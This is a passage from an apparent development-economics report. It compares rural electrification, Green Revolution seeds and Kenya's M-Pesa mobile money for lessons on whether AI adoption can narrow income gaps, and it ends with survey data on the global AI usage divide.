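The result for larger villages is less certain than the 33 per cent return suggests, since the estimated range around the doubling runs from a substantial fall to more than a tripling. But the pattern makes economic sense. The number of firms grew only in the larger villages, which have more customers for a new shop or mill, and each connection costs less where more people share the equipment. Preonas told the University of Maryland that what reduces poverty might be clinics, schools or roads, or electricity combined with many of these.

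### Electricity and women's time in South Africa

*The Effects of Rural Electrification on Employment* (Dinkelman, 2010) found larger gains from South Africa's programme to connect rural homes after apartheid. Women's employment rose significantly within five years, and men and women both appeared to work longer hours. Dinkelman attributes this to electricity shortening housework and making it possible to run very small businesses from home. Preparing food alone took about three hours a day in rural South Africa, according to a 1997 household survey. Men's earnings rose but women's wages fell, possibly because many women started looking for paid work at the same time.

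South Africa did not choose which places to connect at random, so Dinkelman compared flat places with steep ones. Power lines cost more to build on steep ground, so flatter places were more likely to get them. If slope affects jobs only through electricity, this comparison shows what electricity did. Bensch, Gotz and Ankel-Peters (2020), in *Effects of Rural Electrification on Employment*, repeated the analysis and doubted that assumption. Flat land might also be easier to farm or reach by road, for instance, and either could create jobs.

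*Rural electrification, gender and the labor market* (2018) compared India and South Africa by other methods, including following the same people over time. In both countries, people with paid work earned more after their homes got electricity, but in South Africa the number of people working did not rise. So there is stronger evidence that electricity helped people who already had jobs than that it helped people find them.

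### Why the results differ

Some of the difference comes from research methods. In Kenya, the homes that already had power belonged to richer families with better houses and more land, so simply comparing homes with and without power would mistake these advantages for effects of electricity. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by offering the subsidies at random, and they suspect that some earlier studies did not fully avoid it.

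The places studied also differed. Burlig and Preonas point out that the largest estimated gains tend to come from studies of big populations, such as whole Indian states, which include towns and factories. Recent programmes connect the remaining villages without power, which governments often reached last because they were small or remote. A new business there has few people to sell to.

How people used the electricity probably matters as much. The newly connected Kenyan homes used about 11 kilowatt-hours a month, enough to run a one-kilowatt hotplate for about 20 minutes a day, which cannot save three hours of cooking. Families bought a few televisions and irons but not much else. Lee and colleagues calculated that a connection would be worth at least $1,857 to a household that used as much electricity as the Nairobi average, far more than the connection costs to provide. Its value depends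 on appliances, which poor families can't easily afford.

A shortage of credit explains part of the low demand. When Lee and colleagues asked Kenyan households whether they would pay $171 for an electricity connection, 58 per cent said yes. Only 27 per cent said yes when asked whether they would pay within six weeks, which is close to the 24 per cent who actually paid. But a shortage of credit cannot explain why households connected for free were hardly better off two and a half years later, unless it also stopped them from buying appliances.

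Service was poor as well. Kenyan households waited an average of 188 days for power. In little more than a year, 29 of the 150 transformers had long outages, which lasted four months on average. Contractors also put up 21 per cent fewer poles than budgeted. Lee and colleagues estimated that each connection would be worth $83 more than it cost, instead of $593 less, if the utility fixed all of these problems, families could borrow and incomes grew steadily for 30 years. In India, the estimated gains in larger villages were greater in districts with a better supply.

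The studies also tracked results for different lengths of time. Two or three years may be too short for a family to save for a refrigerator or for a village to attract a mill. Lee and colleagues accept this, but they looked for early signs of later gains, such as better schoolwork, and found almost none.

### What carries over to a technology on a phone

AI does not have electricity's connection costs. A person who already has a phone and a signal can start using a chatbot in minutes, with no poles, contractors or six-month wait. This difference matters a great deal because, in the Kenyan study, small benefits had to justify a cost of $739. If an AI adviser brought a household the same $147 of value and cost $5 to provide, it would be an excellent investment, but it would leave the family about as poor as before. We can therefore learn little from the Kenyan study about whether cheap AI is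 worth having, but quite a lot about whether having it is enough to close a gap in income.

Phones have also been less limited by the shortage of power. In the Kenyan communities that did not get subsidies, 85 per cent of households owned a mobile phone when the researchers returned, although only about 12 per cent had a grid connection. People can charge a phone at a neighbour's house or a shop, but they cannot run a refrigerator that way.

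People also need fertiliser and medicine to act on AI's farming and health advice, much as they need appliances to benefit from electricity. Small markets limit the gains from AI too, as they do with electricity in small villages. Business advice is worth less to a shopkeeper with 300 possible customers than to one with 20,000, unless it helps her sell elsewhere.

The American factories are the closest parallel, because their owners had electricity for decades before they reorganised work around it. Suppose the furniture workshop's AI agent prepares a price quotation in a minute, but the owner still checks every quotation on Friday evening. Customers wait as long as they did before. To serve them faster, she has to set rules for prices, let the agent send routine quotations and handle only unusual orders herself. This takes some effort and involves some risk, but it doesn't require a new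 building.

Poor firms may have an advantage here, as Gerschenkron would have expected. American owners waited partly because their steam factories were still usable, while many small firms in poor countries have no old computer systems or office departments to protect. These firms also don't have to wait for the price of AI to fall, as American manufacturers did for cheap electricity.

They also lack two things that helped American firms in the 1920s. Those firms could finance new plants during an investment boom, and they had a strong reason to save labour because wages had jumped. Where clerks and assistants are cheap, an owner gains less by redesigning work to need fewer of them. She might still reorganise to serve more customers, but that again depends on demand.

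Nearly forty years separated the first generating stations from the productivity surge, so a year-long trial of AI could easily miss its most important effects. But supporters of any technology can always ask for more time, so a better test is to look for the changes that would have to come before large gains. With electricity, those were new appliances, new firms and rearranged factories. For AI, they would include firms changing who does which job, and small businesses taking on work they used to turn away. Growth in the number of users would not show that these changes were happening.

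## The Green Revolution: who gained from better seeds

Electricity did little for Kenyan families that could not afford appliances. Seeds are more like cheap AI than electricity is, because they cost little, neighbours can share them, and farmers can use a plant breeder's knowledge without learning it. In the late 1960s, new varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests in Asia and Latin America so quickly that William Gaud, who ran the American aid agency USAID, called the change a "Green Revolution" (Hazell 2003, *Green Revolution*).

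Farmers in one eastern Indian village began planting a rice called IR8. One family's profits paid for their son, Prabhu Pingali, to go to school and then college, according to Stanford's *Food security experts review mixed outcomes of the Green Revolution*. He became a leading specialist in agricultural development. Families without land could not have earned such profits, since they would have had no rice to sell.

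### Why the seeds needed water, fertiliser and credit

Traditional wheat and rice plants were tall and tended to topple over when heavily fertilised. Breeders solved this by crossing them with short plants. The new "semi-dwarf" varieties had stiff straw that could support heavy heads of grain, and they put more of their energy into grain and less into stalks and leaves (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, *Two Blades of Grass*, 2021). Many also ripened sooner, so farmers could grow an extra crop each year.

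The new varieties usually outyielded the old ones even with the same inputs, but they did best with plenty of water and fertiliser. *Green Revolution* (Pingali, 2012), a review of the evidence, reports that new wheat varieties raised yields by 40 per cent on irrigated land with modest fertiliser, but often by no more than 10 per cent on dry land. Asia had already invested heavily in irrigation, so better seeds were the main thing many of its farmers lacked.

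*Fertilizing growth* uses data from many countries to estimate how much fertiliser and modern seed each add to cereal yields. A country that harvests 1,500 kilograms of cereals per hectare could expect 147 to 462 more if it raised fertiliser use from 15 to 65 kilograms per hectare. Raising the share of modern seed from 10 to 50 per cent could add up to 480. Seed and fertiliser therefore matter about equally, and a farmer who can afford only the seed misses much of the gain.

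Farmers have to pay for fertiliser months before they sell the harvest. *Beer, barley, livestock, milk*, a study of farming in Rajasthan, reports that farmers in India mostly needed cash or credit to buy fertiliser, which favoured larger farms. Malawi's government reduced this cost by subsidising inputs for small farmers, and the country harvested more maize than it needed in 2006 and 2007. *Input Subsidies to Improve Smallholder Maize Productivity in Malawi* credits the subsidies but acknowledges that the rains were good in both seasons.

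### What the seeds did for harvests and incomes

Evenson and Gollin (2001), in *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century*, counted more than 8,000 new varieties of 11 food crops between 1965 and 1998. They estimated that breeding produced more than half of the growth in agricultural productivity in developing countries. Using a model of world food markets, they calculated that without this breeding, food prices in 1999 would have been 35 to 66 per cent higher, and the share of young children in developing countries who were malnourished would have been 6 to 8 percentage points higher.

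The effect on whole economies is harder to measure, because a country that spreads good seeds may also build good roads and schools. Gollin and colleagues dealt with this by using the dates when international research centres first released new varieties of each crop. The centres offered the varieties to all countries at about the same time, so the dates had little to do with how well any one country was run. New wheat, rice and maize came out in the mid-1960s, and new varieties of most other crops followed around 1980 or later.

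The researchers first compared crops within each of 90 developing countries. They followed 16 crops that received new varieties and nine minor ones, such as quinoa and buckwheat, that did not. Yields of the two groups followed the same trend until the new varieties appeared. Ten years after release, yields of the improved crops had risen 9 per cent relative to those of the others, and after 40 years they had risen 75 per cent.

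They then predicted each country's gain from what it was growing in the early 1960s. For example, if new seeds raised wheat and rice yields by 60 per cent and did nothing for other crops, overall yields would rise by 48 per cent in a country where wheat and rice make up 80 per cent of food output, and by 12 per cent where they make up 20 per cent. With the real figures, the average predicted gain was 44 per cent by 2010.

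Around 1975, the economies of countries that farmed more wheat, rice and maize began to grow faster than the others. From this pattern, Gollin and colleagues estimated that a ten-year delay in the Green Revolution would have cut income per person in the developing world by 17 per cent in 2010. The average loss would have been $1,273, but $392 in the least developed countries. The effect on income was larger than the effect on farming alone, partly because better harvests let people leave farming for more productive work. Families also had fewer children, and the resulting rise in workers per dependant accounts for about a fifth of the gain.

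Gollin and colleagues also estimated that without the Green Revolution, incomes would be only about half as high, but they consider that scenario somewhat implausible because someone else would probably have bred better seeds eventually. Even the 17 per cent estimate holds only if nothing else favoured countries growing wheat, rice and maize after 1965. South Korea, for instance, built up export industries in those years. The countries grew similarly before 1965, which makes the comparison more credible but doesn't rule out a separate cause that began later.

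### Why Africa gained late

By 1998 farmers were growing modern varieties on 82 per cent of the planted area in Asian countries but on only 27 per cent in Africa, according to Pingali. The research centres shared their seeds freely, and farmers could save seed from each harvest or get it from neighbours, so lack of access cannot explain a gap of that size.

Crop varieties do best in the climate and soil, and against the pests, that they were bred for. Evenson and Gollin give an example from the United States, where farmers in Alabama adopted hybrid maize about 20 years after farmers in Iowa. The varieties that did well in Iowa were of no use in Alabama, so farmers there had to wait for local breeders to develop their own.

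In the 1960s and 1970s, research programmes tried a shortcut in Africa by bringing in varieties from Asia and Latin America instead of breeding from local plants. IAASTD's *Global Report*, an international assessment of agricultural research, reports that some of these did worse than the traditional varieties and that most farmers ignored the imported ones. Varieties that suited African conditions did not appear until the 1980s.

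Many Africans also depended on cassava, sorghum and millet. Breeders had much less research to build on for these crops than for wheat, rice and maize, which scientists in rich countries had been improving for decades.

Evenson and Gollin think this delay in research matters more than Africa's weak institutions. African governments were spending at least as large a share of the value of farm output on research and farm advice as Asian governments were. Hazell puts more weight on bad roads, scarce irrigation and policies that held down the prices farmers received. Pingali adds that land was plentiful in much of Africa, so farmers had less reason to raise yields.

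Adoption rose once suitable seeds arrived, which supports Evenson and Gollin's argument. By 2005, modern varieties covered 45 per cent of the maize area in sub-Saharan Africa. Evenson and Gollin also suggest that Africans used little fertiliser because they still grew traditional varieties that made poor use of it. If so, the apparent shortage of fertiliser was partly a result of the lack of suitable seeds. But better seeds did not remove every obstacle, and yield gains for sorghum and millet were modest even after new varieties came out.

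Asia needed local breeding too. According to Evenson and Gollin, the first semi-dwarf rices would have suited only about 35 per cent of India's rice land. Later varieties with resistance to local pests and diseases raised the share to more than 80 per cent.

### Pests that attract inventors

Economists call a technology inappropriate when it suits the place where it was developed but not the place where others try to use it. Moscona (2023), presenting work with Sastry, measured this by counting agricultural patents on individual pests and plant diseases. Those found in the United States are each the subject of 57 patents on average, compared with 11 for those not found there. For pests and diseases found in only one country, the average is 42 patents if that country is the United States, 2 if India and 1 if Brazil.

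American inventors file many patents of all kinds, which probably explains part of the difference. Patent data also leave out much of the public research behind the Green Revolution. But they show where private inventors direct their effort, which is mostly toward problems in places where customers can pay.

Public money filled this gap for wheat and rice. Aid donors and the Ford and Rockefeller foundations paid for the international centres, and national programmes adapted the results. The centres employed only about 4 per cent of the wheat researchers in developing countries and about 3 per cent of the maize researchers. Yet 36 per cent of all new varieties across the 11 crops came from crosses the centres had made.

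Open-weight AI models could support the same division of labour, with one expensive shared base and many cheap local versions. Adapting an AI tool should also be faster than breeding a crop variety, which took ten years or more. But a model trained on patients or fields elsewhere can fail much as Asian rice did in Africa, and free access to the model does not fund the local data collection that would fix it.

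### When refusing a better seed makes sense

Hybrid maize raises average farm profits dramatically in trials, yet many Kenyan farmers do not plant it. Suri (2009), in *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, suggests that the reason is variation between farms rather than farmers' ignorance, with both benefits and costs differing so much that the average is a poor guide to any one farm.

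Suri estimated how much each group of Kenyan farmers would gain from switching to hybrid seed. Those whose harvests would have risen most did not use it, because poor infrastructure made it expensive to get. Others gained less but could get it more cheaply, and they planted it. A third group gained nothing on balance and used it in some years but not others.

Here is an example with invented figures:

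| Farmer | Extra maize from hybrid seed | Cost of getting and using it | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from a paved road | $100 | $120 | −$20 |
| Near a town | $60 | $30 | $30 |
| On poorer soil near a town | $30 | $30 | $0 |

The average farmer here gains about $3, but only the one near a town has a clear reason to plant the seed. Teaching the remote farmer about hybrid maize would change nothing, but if a road cut her costs to $40, she would gain the most of the three.

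Suri's estimate for the remote farmers depends on her model, because nobody could observe what hybrid seed would have yielded in fields where farmers never planted it. But if she is right, a survey that counts every non-user as badly informed will misclassify farmers who made a sensible decision. Similarly, a shopkeeper who tries an AI chatbot and gives it up may have found that its advice doesn't earn enough to justify the time and data it takes.

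### Cheaper food and unequal farms

Critics argued early on that the new seeds mostly benefited large farms, which had better access to water and credit. In *Did the Green Revolution Concentrate Incomes?*, Freebairn (1995) reviewed 25 years of research reports to determine what they showed overall and why their findings differed. Mousa cites a review of studies in which inequality rose between farms and between regions.

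The conclusions of such reviews depend partly on when researchers did their fieldwork. Hazell writes that studies from soon after the seeds arrived gave some support to the critics, while later ones are more mixed because many small farmers adopted the seeds after a delay. Hazell and Ramasamy's *The Green Revolution reconsidered* found that nearly all farmers in southern India eventually adopted them, and that small farmers and landless labourers there gained proportionally as much as large farmers. Chaudhry's *Green Revolution and Redistribution of Rural Incomes* found that the income gap between small and large farms in Pakistan narrowed.

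When large and small farms gain by the same percentage, the absolute gap between them still widens, and very small farms may stay poor even if that percentage is large. In eastern India, most farms are too small for irrigation and higher yields to raise their incomes by much, according to *Farm size limits agriculture's poverty reduction potential in Eastern India*.

Pingali reports that women farmers gained proportionally less than men, largely because the programmes that spread the seeds dealt with men. Studies find that women farm as efficiently as men when they have the same land and equipment.

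The wider gap was between regions. Suppose three farmers each sell 100 bags of grain at $10, and bigger harvests elsewhere then push the price down to $8. By Pingali's figures for wheat, the farmer on irrigated land now sells 140 bags for $1,120, and the one on dry land sells 110 bags for $880. The third has no suitable seeds, so still sells 100 bags and gets $800. The first farmer also has to pay for extra fertiliser. A landless family that used to spend $500 a year on grain saves $100, if it keeps its work.

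In this example, the new seeds help the landless family and make two of the three farmers poorer. *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000* likewise concluded that consumers generally benefited, but farmers benefited only where their costs fell by more than prices. It adds that Alabama's maize growers were worse off in this way for 20 years, and African farmers for much longer.

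Cheaper food mattered a great deal to the poor, who spend a larger share of their income on it. When the price of rice fell in Bangladesh between 1992 and 2000, households ate the same amount of rice but spent more on other foods, and their children were better nourished. Hazell thinks the largest benefits to the poor came indirectly, through food prices, migration and jobs outside farming. The share of Asians living in poverty fell from nearly three in five in 1975 to less than one in three in 1995, though the seeds were only one of the causes.

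Some people in dry regions also gained by moving to irrigated ones for work, and Pingali cites studies in which this migration evened out wages between rice-growing areas. Hazell thinks such benefits were rarely enough to keep the income gap between regions from widening. In India, poverty barely fell in many dry areas while irrigated areas progressed.

### Who had a reason to go to school

Nelson and Phelps predicted that education would pay more when technology advanced faster. India offered a good test, because the new seeds raised productivity a great deal in some regions and little in others. Foster and Rosenzweig (1996) found that schooling paid farmers most in regions where productivity grew fastest.

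A farmer with new seeds has to decide which to plant, how much fertiliser to buy and whether the seeds or the weather caused last year's poor crop. Schooling may help with such decisions, but it did little to raise the productivity of labourers who only did menial work, such as weeding under someone else's instructions.

Landowning families, unlike landless ones, therefore had a new reason to educate their children. Rosenzweig describes landless households in India whose incomes grew in the early years of the Green Revolution but who had an incentive to cut back on schooling. The government built schools in ways that partly offset this effect. In his view, the underlying problem was that schooling brought no return in work outside farming, so educating a landless child did not pay.

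A chatbot could have weakened or strengthened the link between schooling and farm profits, depending on how much schooling farmers needed to judge its advice. Either way, it would have done little for labourers who made no decisions about the crop, unless it helped them find work that involved such decisions.

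## Mobile money: a technology that stood in for missing banks

Improved seeds most helped farmers who had water, fertiliser and some schooling. Using mobile money required much less, which is partly why people who hope AI will let poor countries leapfrog often mention it. The best-known service is M-Pesa ("M" for mobile, *pesa* for "money" in Swahili), which the phone company Safaricom launched in Kenya in March 2007.

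Kenya had fewer than 1,000 bank branches at the time, and the average household lived 9.2 kilometres from one, according to *Mobile Money*, a research review by Suri, Aker and colleagues (2023). Many Kenyans worked far from home and supported relatives in their villages. They carried the money themselves or gave it to a friend or a bus driver, and some of it was stolen on the way. In a survey reported in *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs* (Jack and Suri, 2014), the money families received came from an average of 200 kilometres away, about a $5 bus ride.

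### How a payment works

Suppose a cook in Nairobi wants to send her father 1,000 shillings, which was about $13 in M-Pesa's early years. She takes the cash to an agent, usually a shopkeeper who sells phone credit, groceries or petrol. The agent keeps the notes and transfers 1,000 shillings of "e-money", an electronic balance, from his account to hers. She chooses her father's number from a menu on her phone and sends him the balance by text message, for a fee of 30 shillings. Her father visits an agent near his village, transfers the balance to that agent and collects cash, minus a fee of 1 to 2 per cent. The whole payment costs less than 70 cents.

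The father's agent pays him from the till, so no banknotes travel from Nairobi to the village. Agents therefore need a stock of both cash and e-money. An agent will run out of cash in a village where most people withdraw money, and out of e-money in a city where most people deposit it. Agents can exchange cash and e-money with Safaricom or, since 2009, with a bank. Most agents did this almost daily.

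Safaricom put customers' cash in trust accounts at three commercial banks. Customers earned no interest, and under Kenyan rules the interest on the trust accounts went to charity. The central bank also limited how much a customer could send or hold.

The service was originally meant for small loans. In 2000 the British government funded a project to improve access to financial services, and awarded £1 million to Vodafone, the British company that part-owns Safaricom. Customers in the pilot mostly wanted to send money to one another, so the company rebuilt the service around transfers.

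By April 2011, about 70 per cent of Kenyan adults had a mobile money account, and there were about 28,000 agents. Banks had added fewer than 200 branches between 2008 and 2010.

### Help after a bad month

Poor families in Kenya rarely have formal insurance. When somebody falls ill or a crop fails, they rely on relatives, who may live far away. To test whether M-Pesa made this help more dependable, Jack and Suri interviewed the same households twice between late 2008 and early 2010. After a shock such as an illness or a lost job, spending per person fell by about 7 per cent in households that did not use M-Pesa, but did not detectably fall in households that used it.

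People who sign up for a new service may already be better at coping with trouble. Jack and Suri therefore also compared households by how close they lived to agents, whose number grew fourfold between the two rounds of interviews, and found a similar pattern. A likely cause is that after a shock, M-Pesa users were about 13 percentage points more likely to receive money from others, and they received it from more people. The benefit was clearest among the poorest three-fifths of households, since richer ones could already get through a bad month.

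Alinaghi (2019), in *Risk sharing and transaction costs*, independently rebuilt the analysis and got nearly the same results. She could not confirm that the effect differed between urban and rural areas. Researchers have since found similar protection in Mozambique, Bangladesh, Tanzania and Uganda.

### The 194,000 households

Suri and Jack interviewed the households until 2014 to see whether M-Pesa, besides protecting families in bad months, also reduced poverty in the longer run. In *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (2016), they estimated that it had lifted 194,000 Kenyan households, or 2 per cent, out of extreme poverty and had led 185,000 women to take up business or retail as their main work.

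By 2014 almost every household used mobile money, so comparing users with non-users would have shown little. Suri and Jack instead counted the agents within a kilometre of each home, and compared households that gained many agents between 2008 and 2010 with others in the same small administrative area that gained few or none. They ignored agents who arrived after 2010, because by then companies may have been placing them in the most promising areas.

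| Effect of each extra agent nearby | All households | Headed by men | Headed by women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per person in 2014 | +1.2% | +0.9% | +3.1% |
| Growth in spending per person, 2008 to 2014 | no clear effect | −0.5% | +1.4% |
| Share in extreme poverty | −0.7 points | −0.6 points | −1.5 points |

Households headed by women gained most. Where six agents opened nearby, these households spent about 18.5 per cent more per person in 2014 than similar households with no new agents nearby. Their extreme poverty rate was 9 percentage points lower, in a sample where 43 per cent of people were extremely poor. Suri and Jack think savings and better-paid work explain part of these gains.

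In the first two rows of the table, spending in 2014 rises by 1.2 per cent with each extra agent, but growth in spending since 2008 does not rise. So households that later gained more agents must already have been spending more in 2008. M-Pesa, which was more than a year old by then, may already have started to help them, or agents may have opened in places that were better off to begin with. For households headed by women, the growth figure is positive but less than half the 2014 figure.

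The national total is also an extrapolation. Paul Gubbins, a data analyst, points out in *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study* (Gubbins, 2017) that nearly two-thirds of the households in the first survey were urban, more than double the national share. The sample also left out the poorest northern areas. Outside Nairobi, which the researchers later dropped, they could not interview 35 per cent of the households again in 2014, though adjusting for this did not change the main findings. The percentage is unclear too, because the paper gives Kenya's total as 5 million households, which would make 194,000 nearly 4 per cent.

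### The critics' case

In 2019 Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere published *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?*, a paper that attacked both the estimate and the enthusiasm it had caused. They compared the estimate to an influential 1998 study of small loans in Bangladesh, which helped spread microcredit around the world before other researchers overturned its findings.

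Their most serious objection is that Suri and Jack may have cause and effect the wrong way round. Agents want customers with money, so they may open where people are already getting richer. Suri and Jack had anticipated this, and showed that the growth in agents was unrelated to most household characteristics in 2008, and that food spending in 2007, before the effects of M-Pesa could show, did not predict where agents would open. They argue that Safaricom had too many applications to pick the best places. But Gubbins notes that agents multiplied faster where more people already had bank accounts, and even if Safaricom approved shops haphazardly, more shops may have applied in growing neighbourhoods.

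Bateman and colleagues also wrongly say that the study has no control group. The households that gained no agents, 55 per cent of the sample, serve as one, although assignment was not random.

Another objection concerns the small businesses that women opened. Almost 46 per cent of small Kenyan businesses close within a year, according to a government survey that Bateman and colleagues cite, and the survivors may take customers from other poor traders. The closures matter less than Bateman and colleagues suggest, because a family whose kiosk failed in 2012 would already have had less to spend in 2014. The lost customers are a bigger problem. If a woman who lives near new agents opens a kiosk and takes 100 shillings a day from a rival who lives farther away, the two households together are no better off, but the gap between them grows by 200 shillings a day. That entire increase would appear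 in the study as a benefit of M-Pesa.

Bateman and colleagues also argue that the study measured savings but not debts. M-Pesa made no loans itself, but it became the channel for M-Shwari, which offers small instant loans and had more than 15 million accounts by 2019. Some borrowers used the money to gamble. The criticism is fair, because a family that borrows to buy food looks better off until it has to repay.

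Finally, they point out that relatives can only send money if they have some. The table fits that concern, because spending grew faster in households headed by women and slightly slower in those headed by men. Gubbins suggests that M-Pesa may have helped better-off households support poorer ones. That would still reduce poverty, but it would not make Kenya richer.

Suri and Jack have not withdrawn the finding, and the 2023 review, which Suri edited with Jack and others, still reports that M-Pesa reduced poverty. George Nyabuga of the University of Nairobi had earlier defended the research in Business Daily, in reply to a 2018 newspaper article by Bateman. His piece, *Why criticism of fintechs' role in war on poverty is totally misplaced*, argued that the research had passed peer review and that nobody had produced a better study. Neither point addresses the question of where agents chose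 to open. The evidence that M-Pesa protects families in hard times is strong, while the figure of 194,000 is plausible but rough. Even if it is exactly right, most of Kenya's extreme poverty remained.

### Why it stalled in South Africa

Vodacom, South Africa's leading mobile operator, expected to sign up 10 million M-Pesa customers there in three years. After six years it had 76,000 active users, according to the BBC's *Why M-Pesa failed in South Africa*, and it closed the service in June 2016.

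Most South Africans had less need for M-Pesa. Quartz's *Vodacom has given up on revolutionary mobile money service M-Pesa* reported that about 77 per cent of adults already had access to banking, and that banks were opening small branches in neglected areas and offering money transfers. Rules were also tighter, and Vodacom had to work with a bank. Nadir Khamissa, who ran a rival payments company, told TechCentral that he blamed heavy regulation, Vodacom's attempt to do too much too quickly, and customers' lack of trust in the service.

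*Five reasons M-Pesa failed in South Africa*, a commentary in Kenya's *The Standard*, disputes that banks were the obstacle, since M-Pesa kept growing in Kenya after banks there began to use agents. It argues that Kenya had more demand for sending money because each worker there supports more children and old people. But Kenyan banks got permission to use agents only in 2010, when M-Pesa already had millions of customers. In South Africa, M-Pesa had to win people over from established banks.

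Kenya's service also benefited from a dominant company and a tolerant regulator. Safaricom had 78 per cent of the country's mobile market in 2010, so most people already knew and trusted it, and a payment service becomes more useful to people as more of their relatives join. When Kenya's banks lobbied the central bank to restrict M-Pesa, an audit found few problems and the regulator let it continue. Vodacom also led its market, so a strong operator was not enough.

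Nigeria's need for banking services was not enough to make mobile money succeed either. Only 9 per cent of adults there used it in 2021, compared with 67 per cent in Kenya. Financial Access Initiative's *When is Fintech Pro-Poor?* reports that complicated regulation kept new companies out, and in 2015 Nigeria had fewer mobile money agents than bank branches. Uganda, where mobile money succeeded, had nearly 90 agents for every branch. With so few countries and so many differences between them, nobody can say how much each factor contributed. LSE (2020) describes mixed results from attempts to copy M-Pesa in countries ranging from Afghanistan to Romania.

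### Replacing the branch but not the bank

M-Pesa made bank branches less necessary, but it still relied on banks to keep customers' money safe. It also relied on a central bank to supervise it, on government identity cards to register customers, and on thousands of shops with working capital. In Kenya, a new agent needed a bank account, an internet connection and about $1,000 for a first stock of e-money.

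M-Pesa also paid no interest and offered no loans of its own. But Suri and Jack found that people with more M-Pesa agents nearby became more likely to open a bank account, possibly because banks began to compete or work with M-Pesa. A substitute for some of a bank's services seems to have increased demand for the others.

### What the case suggests about leapfrogging

Mousa argues that mobile money worked because it suited its setting, relieved the shortage that mattered and left the gains with the people who needed them. The Kenyan record suggests four conditions for leapfrogging: the tool relieves the binding constraint, runs on equipment people already own, takes little skill to use and leaves most of the benefit with its users.

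M-Pesa gave people a cheap way to move money, which they had lacked. Families received cash, so they could buy whatever else they needed, such as medicine, seed or a bus ticket, as long as somebody nearby sold it. Advice from a general AI assistant is less flexible, so it can fill the gap only where knowledge is what people lack.

In an exchange with Zimmerman and Meinrath, Ignacio Mas argued that mobile money succeeded by using shops and phones that poor people already knew, instead of new equipment. AI partly does the same, since some services work on a basic phone, but the most capable assistants do not.

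AI is as easy to start using as M-Pesa, perhaps easier, because people can just ask a question, but checking its answers can take considerable skill. An M-Pesa customer finds out immediately whether the money has arrived, and an agent can explain the menu. A farmer may wait months to learn whether a chatbot was right about a pest, and has no agent to ask.

M-Pesa's users kept most of its benefit, although Bateman and colleagues dispute that the gains stayed in Kenya. Safaricom made $620 million in 2019 across all its services, and Vodafone and other private investors, mostly foreign, own 65 per cent of it. If the company had paid out all its profit and all those investors lived abroad, about $8 per Kenyan would have left the country that year, roughly what the average person in Suri and Jack's sample spent in three days. A customer who avoided a $5 bus ride saved more than $4 on a single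 transfer. Not all mobile money users got the official price, however. In Ghana, agents overcharged on 27 per cent of transactions, and they overcharged women more often than men.

AI currently meets this condition for its users, because free and cheap assistants leave them most of the value, but it does less for the rest of their country. Kenya's government owns 35 per cent of Safaricom, and local shopkeepers earn commission on M-Pesa payments, while a foreign chatbot usually has no local shareholders or agents.

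These conditions would not have been enough in Nigeria, where rules and a sparse agent network held mobile money back. A chatbot avoids some of these problems because it doesn't hold deposits or need a shop in every village. It is also useful to its first user, even if none of her relatives use it.

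## Does AI replace missing capital and institutions?

Unlike M-Pesa, ChatGPT needed no agents, so it spread quickly among people who were already online. According to the World Bank, more than 70 per cent of its traffic came from the United States at launch, but within six months half came from middle-income countries. Those countries have about three-quarters of the world's people, so they were still underrepresented, and the poorest countries were hardly using it.

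### Counting the users

By April 2025, nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT. The share was 5.8 per cent in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 per cent in low-income countries. Because few people in low-income countries are online, the gap is wider across whole populations, with nearly one person in four using ChatGPT in high-income countries and about one in 500 in low-income countries.

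These figures come from Semrush, a company that estimates website traffic, and they count internet addresses instead of people. Someone who uses ChatGPT at home, at work and on a phone may count as three users, while a family sharing one phone counts as one. The figures leave out a farmer who calls an AI voice service. The method also greatly undercounts users in China, which lowers the upper-middle-income figure.

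The gap is too big for such errors to explain. An internet user in a high-income country was 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country. Even if the method had counted every user in rich countries three times and every user in poor countries once, the true ratio would be 12. Jobs in rich countries are about three times as likely to involve work that AI can do as jobs in poor countries, so differences in work explain only part of the gap.

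Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, found that ChatGPT received nearly 50 times as many visits per internet user in high-income countries as in low-income ones in May 2025. The gap in users was 36-fold a month earlier, so most of the difference seems to come from how many people use ChatGPT, not how often each user visits.

Microsoft's more recent estimates cover all generative AI products. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) explains that the company adjusts usage data from its own software for each country's devices, internet access and population. The adjustment matters most where few people own a computer. The table combines that report with Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* and, for the latest quarter, a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

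| Working-age people using AI | Global North | Global South | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the divide as widening, which is true of the absolute gap, but the relative gap has hardly changed. The average for the South also hides large differences between countries. Mahler and colleagues note that in most of sub-Saharan Africa fewer than 10 per cent of working-age people use AI.

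Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of population. Mousa reports scores of 4.6 for Singapore, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria, so the average Singaporean uses Claude about 23 times as much as the average Nigerian. These scores cover only one company's product.

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that, even after adjusting for income and internet access, people use AI less in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where the main languages have little text for training AI.

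### Firms adopt quickly but use AI lightly

Surveys of firms show a smaller gap. The World Bank surveyed 4,205 firms in the United States and six developing countries. In Kenya and Nigeria, the share of firms using any AI rose from under 5 per cent in 2022 to about 40 per cent by 2025, roughly the American rate. In India, 23 per cent of formal firms use AI, compared with 43 per cent in the United States, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*.

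The gap is wider for agents and other software that carries out a whole process, and widest among larger firms:

| Share of firms using | United States | Average of the six developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, firms with 5 to 19 workers | 24% | 17% |
| Agents or automated processes, 5 to 19 workers | 14% | 8% |
| Chatbots, firms with 20 or more workers | 51% | 27% |
| Agents or automated processes, 20 or more workers | 42% | 14% |

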